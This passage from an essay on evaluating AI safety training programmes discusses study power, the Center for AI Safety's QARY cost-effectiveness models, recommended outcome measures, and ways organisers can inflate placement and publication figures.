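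The effect in the last row is roughly what BlueDot Impact claimed for its 2022 course. Few organisations could run a trial that large. BlueDot might, if it had enough qualified applicants to turn some away.

Comparing MATS's roughly 120 offers in summer 2026 with the 63 people on its waiting list could detect an effect of about 22 points or more. Smaller fellowships such as LASR Labs are too small to detect even that on their own. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling data across programmes. This would help, but an average across very different programmes can hide the ones that work, which was the Carpentries' objection to the boot camp study. Pooling should start with programmes that have similar aims and applicants.

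Whatever the study design, evaluators should publish the range of effects consistent with their data. If a small trial shows a gain of 8 points with an interval from −10 to 26, they would be wrong to report "no effect".

### The Center for AI Safety's models

Some organisations have tried to estimate value for money without waiting for such studies. The most explicit attempt is a set of models that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, commissioned to help it choose between programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop AI systems from failing when someone tampers with their inputs. For each participant the model calculates

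QARYs = E × A × ∫ h(t) · v(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt, for t from 0 to 60 years

E is the value of the person's role, which is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student. A is the person's ability. Inside the integral, h is time spent on research, v is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is a discount for later work, and k is the chance that the person is still in AI. The model calculates this with and without the programme and takes the difference.

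The paper's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme they would all choose irrelevant topics. The benefit is

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs

or 58 per million dollars. The model then adds more realistic assumptions one group at a time. The table shows QARYs per million dollars after each step.

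| Programme | Budget | Number of participants | Career prospects added | Ability and relevance added | Productivity, departures and discount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (10 days, school pupils) | $9,000,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS (summer course for undergraduates) | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
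| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The last step cuts the estimates by a factor of 20 to 70, and much of that comes from the discount. CAIS values research 20% less for each year it is delayed. Applying only that discount to the simple example reduces 58 QARYs per million dollars to about 2.9. The argument for such a steep rate is that new research areas grow exponentially, so someone who arrives early influences a far larger share of what follows. Others think the most useful safety research will require studying more advanced AI systems, which would justify a low or even negative rate. The rate also affects the ranking, with the student group joint last at very low rates but first at very high ones, because some of its members are already doctoral students and will publish soon.

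The final result depends even more on assumptions about each topic's relevance. CAIS treats some topics as 10 or 100 times as valuable as adversarial robustness and others as worth nothing. It acknowledges that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change the result a thousandfold.

The model cannot show whether a programme works, because one of its inputs is an estimate of what participants would have done without the programme. The inputs came from surveys of practitioners and from CAIS staff, and the paper describes most of them as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought". The model does not seem designed to favour CAIS, since CAIS's own summer course, MLSS, did badly in it.

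CAIS also modelled programmes for professionals. It estimated that a social event at the NeurIPS conference, which cost $5,200, produced 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per million dollars, about 85 times as many as the best student programme. That is nearly half a QARY for each of roughly 300 people, counting anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. The estimate depends on the assumption that the event made their later research slightly more relevant for years. Some effect is possible, since ninety minutes of conversation did affect what Harvard's medical researchers wrote about, but only a comparison of attendees' publications with those of similar people who did not attend could show whether it was this large.

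The models are more useful for deciding what to measure. They suggest that a fellowship should find out what its alumni and similar people who did not take part work on before it tries to estimate its fixed costs more exactly.

Outsiders can't check the most detailed of the newer estimates. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several in-depth investigations of MATS's impact and published none of them. Of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited, one had published a full cost per outcome. Kairos, another of the 17, had just raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people. Publishing the investigations of MATS would be an easy improvement, even with names and sensitive judgements removed.

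### What to measure, and when

Each of the four kinds of lasting outcome needs its own measure, timetable and comparison.

| Outcome | What to record | When | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Substantial new work, or use by people outside the team | 1 week, 6 months and 2 years | Teams at the same event that got no further support |
| Collaborations | Joint work between people who met there, and whether they repeat it | 1, 2 and 5 years | Pairs who attended but were in different groups |
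| Careers | Date of first paid research post; current employer, role and topic | At application, 18 months and 5 years | Lottery losers or people just below the cut-off |
| The field | Paid posts, supervisors, sources of money, and how long vacancies stay open | Every year for at least 10 years | Similar fields, or places where programmes began later |

Eighteen months is long enough for most fellows to finish an extension and look for work. The five-year check is there because CeMENT's effect on publications took that long to become clear. Repeated joint work matters because collaborators may stop working together after a single paper.

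Ginda and colleagues provide a model for organising this. In the first year of Indiana's dual-doctorate programme, the evaluators mapped how each activity should lead to short-, medium- and long-term outcomes. They combined university records, attendance lists, yearly surveys and publications, and drew the network of co-authors as it changed. The plan depends on early successes leading to later ones, and evaluators should test whether they do. If the fellows who are most satisfied in month three are no more likely than others to be doing research in year five, the programme can stop treating satisfaction as an early sign of success.

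Evaluators also need to ask employers whether they could have filled the same posts with equally good people. If they could have done so for 12 of the 18 additional posts in the earlier example, the field gains only six researchers, and the cost per additional researcher rises from $240,000 to $720,000. Participants in the audit's discussion suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done without this candidate. Managers may exaggerate how special their choice was, so evaluators need to check their answers against how many people applied and how long the post stayed open. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that came close to this, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

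### How organisers can inflate the numbers

A programme can raise its placement rate without helping anybody, by admitting people who were already likely to enter the field. Suppose one fellowship raises its fellows' chance of entering the field from 90% to 93%, while another raises it from 30% to 50%. The first reports the higher placement rate, but it adds only three researchers per 100 fellows, while the second adds 20. If donors reward the higher rate, they will push every programme to admit the people who need it least, even if all the reported figures are accurate.

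A programme's results also depend on how it defines a placement. According to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the 80% retention estimate used no formal definition of working in AI safety. About 4.5% of the alumni were at frontier labs but not on safety teams, and a programme could choose whether to count them. It could also count someone who went on to a second fellowship, had secured their job before the course, or was also claimed by three other programmes. The best protection is to report the share of everyone who started the programme, including dropouts, who hold a paid post on a fixed date, and to list employers and roles separately.

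Paper counts are just as easy to raise. A team can split one result into three short papers, a mentor can add fellows to a nearly finished paper, and a programme can steer people towards safe projects that fit into twelve weeks. The count also depends on what qualifies as a publication. In MATS's 2024 survey, the most common kind was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where anyone can publish without peer review. Such posts may be excellent, and an evaluator could judge their quality by asking experts to read a random sample of work by fellows and comparable non-fellows, without telling them which is which.

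Pivotal, a fellowship for AI safety research and policy, reports that fellows rate its quality at 8.8 out of 10. It also warns that such satisfaction scores "could be easily gamed" and are not the same as research impact.

Even a study with a comparison group can mislead if the programme compares its participants with unusually weak rejected applicants, or analyses its data privately and publishes only a good result. One participant in the discussion of the audit noted that MATS could easily do the second with an AI model and its own records. To prevent this, a programme can publish its outcome measures, comparison group and follow-up dates before anyone looks at the results, and have someone who doesn't know who attended classify people's jobs. None of the 17 programmes had specified its outcome measures before a cohort started.
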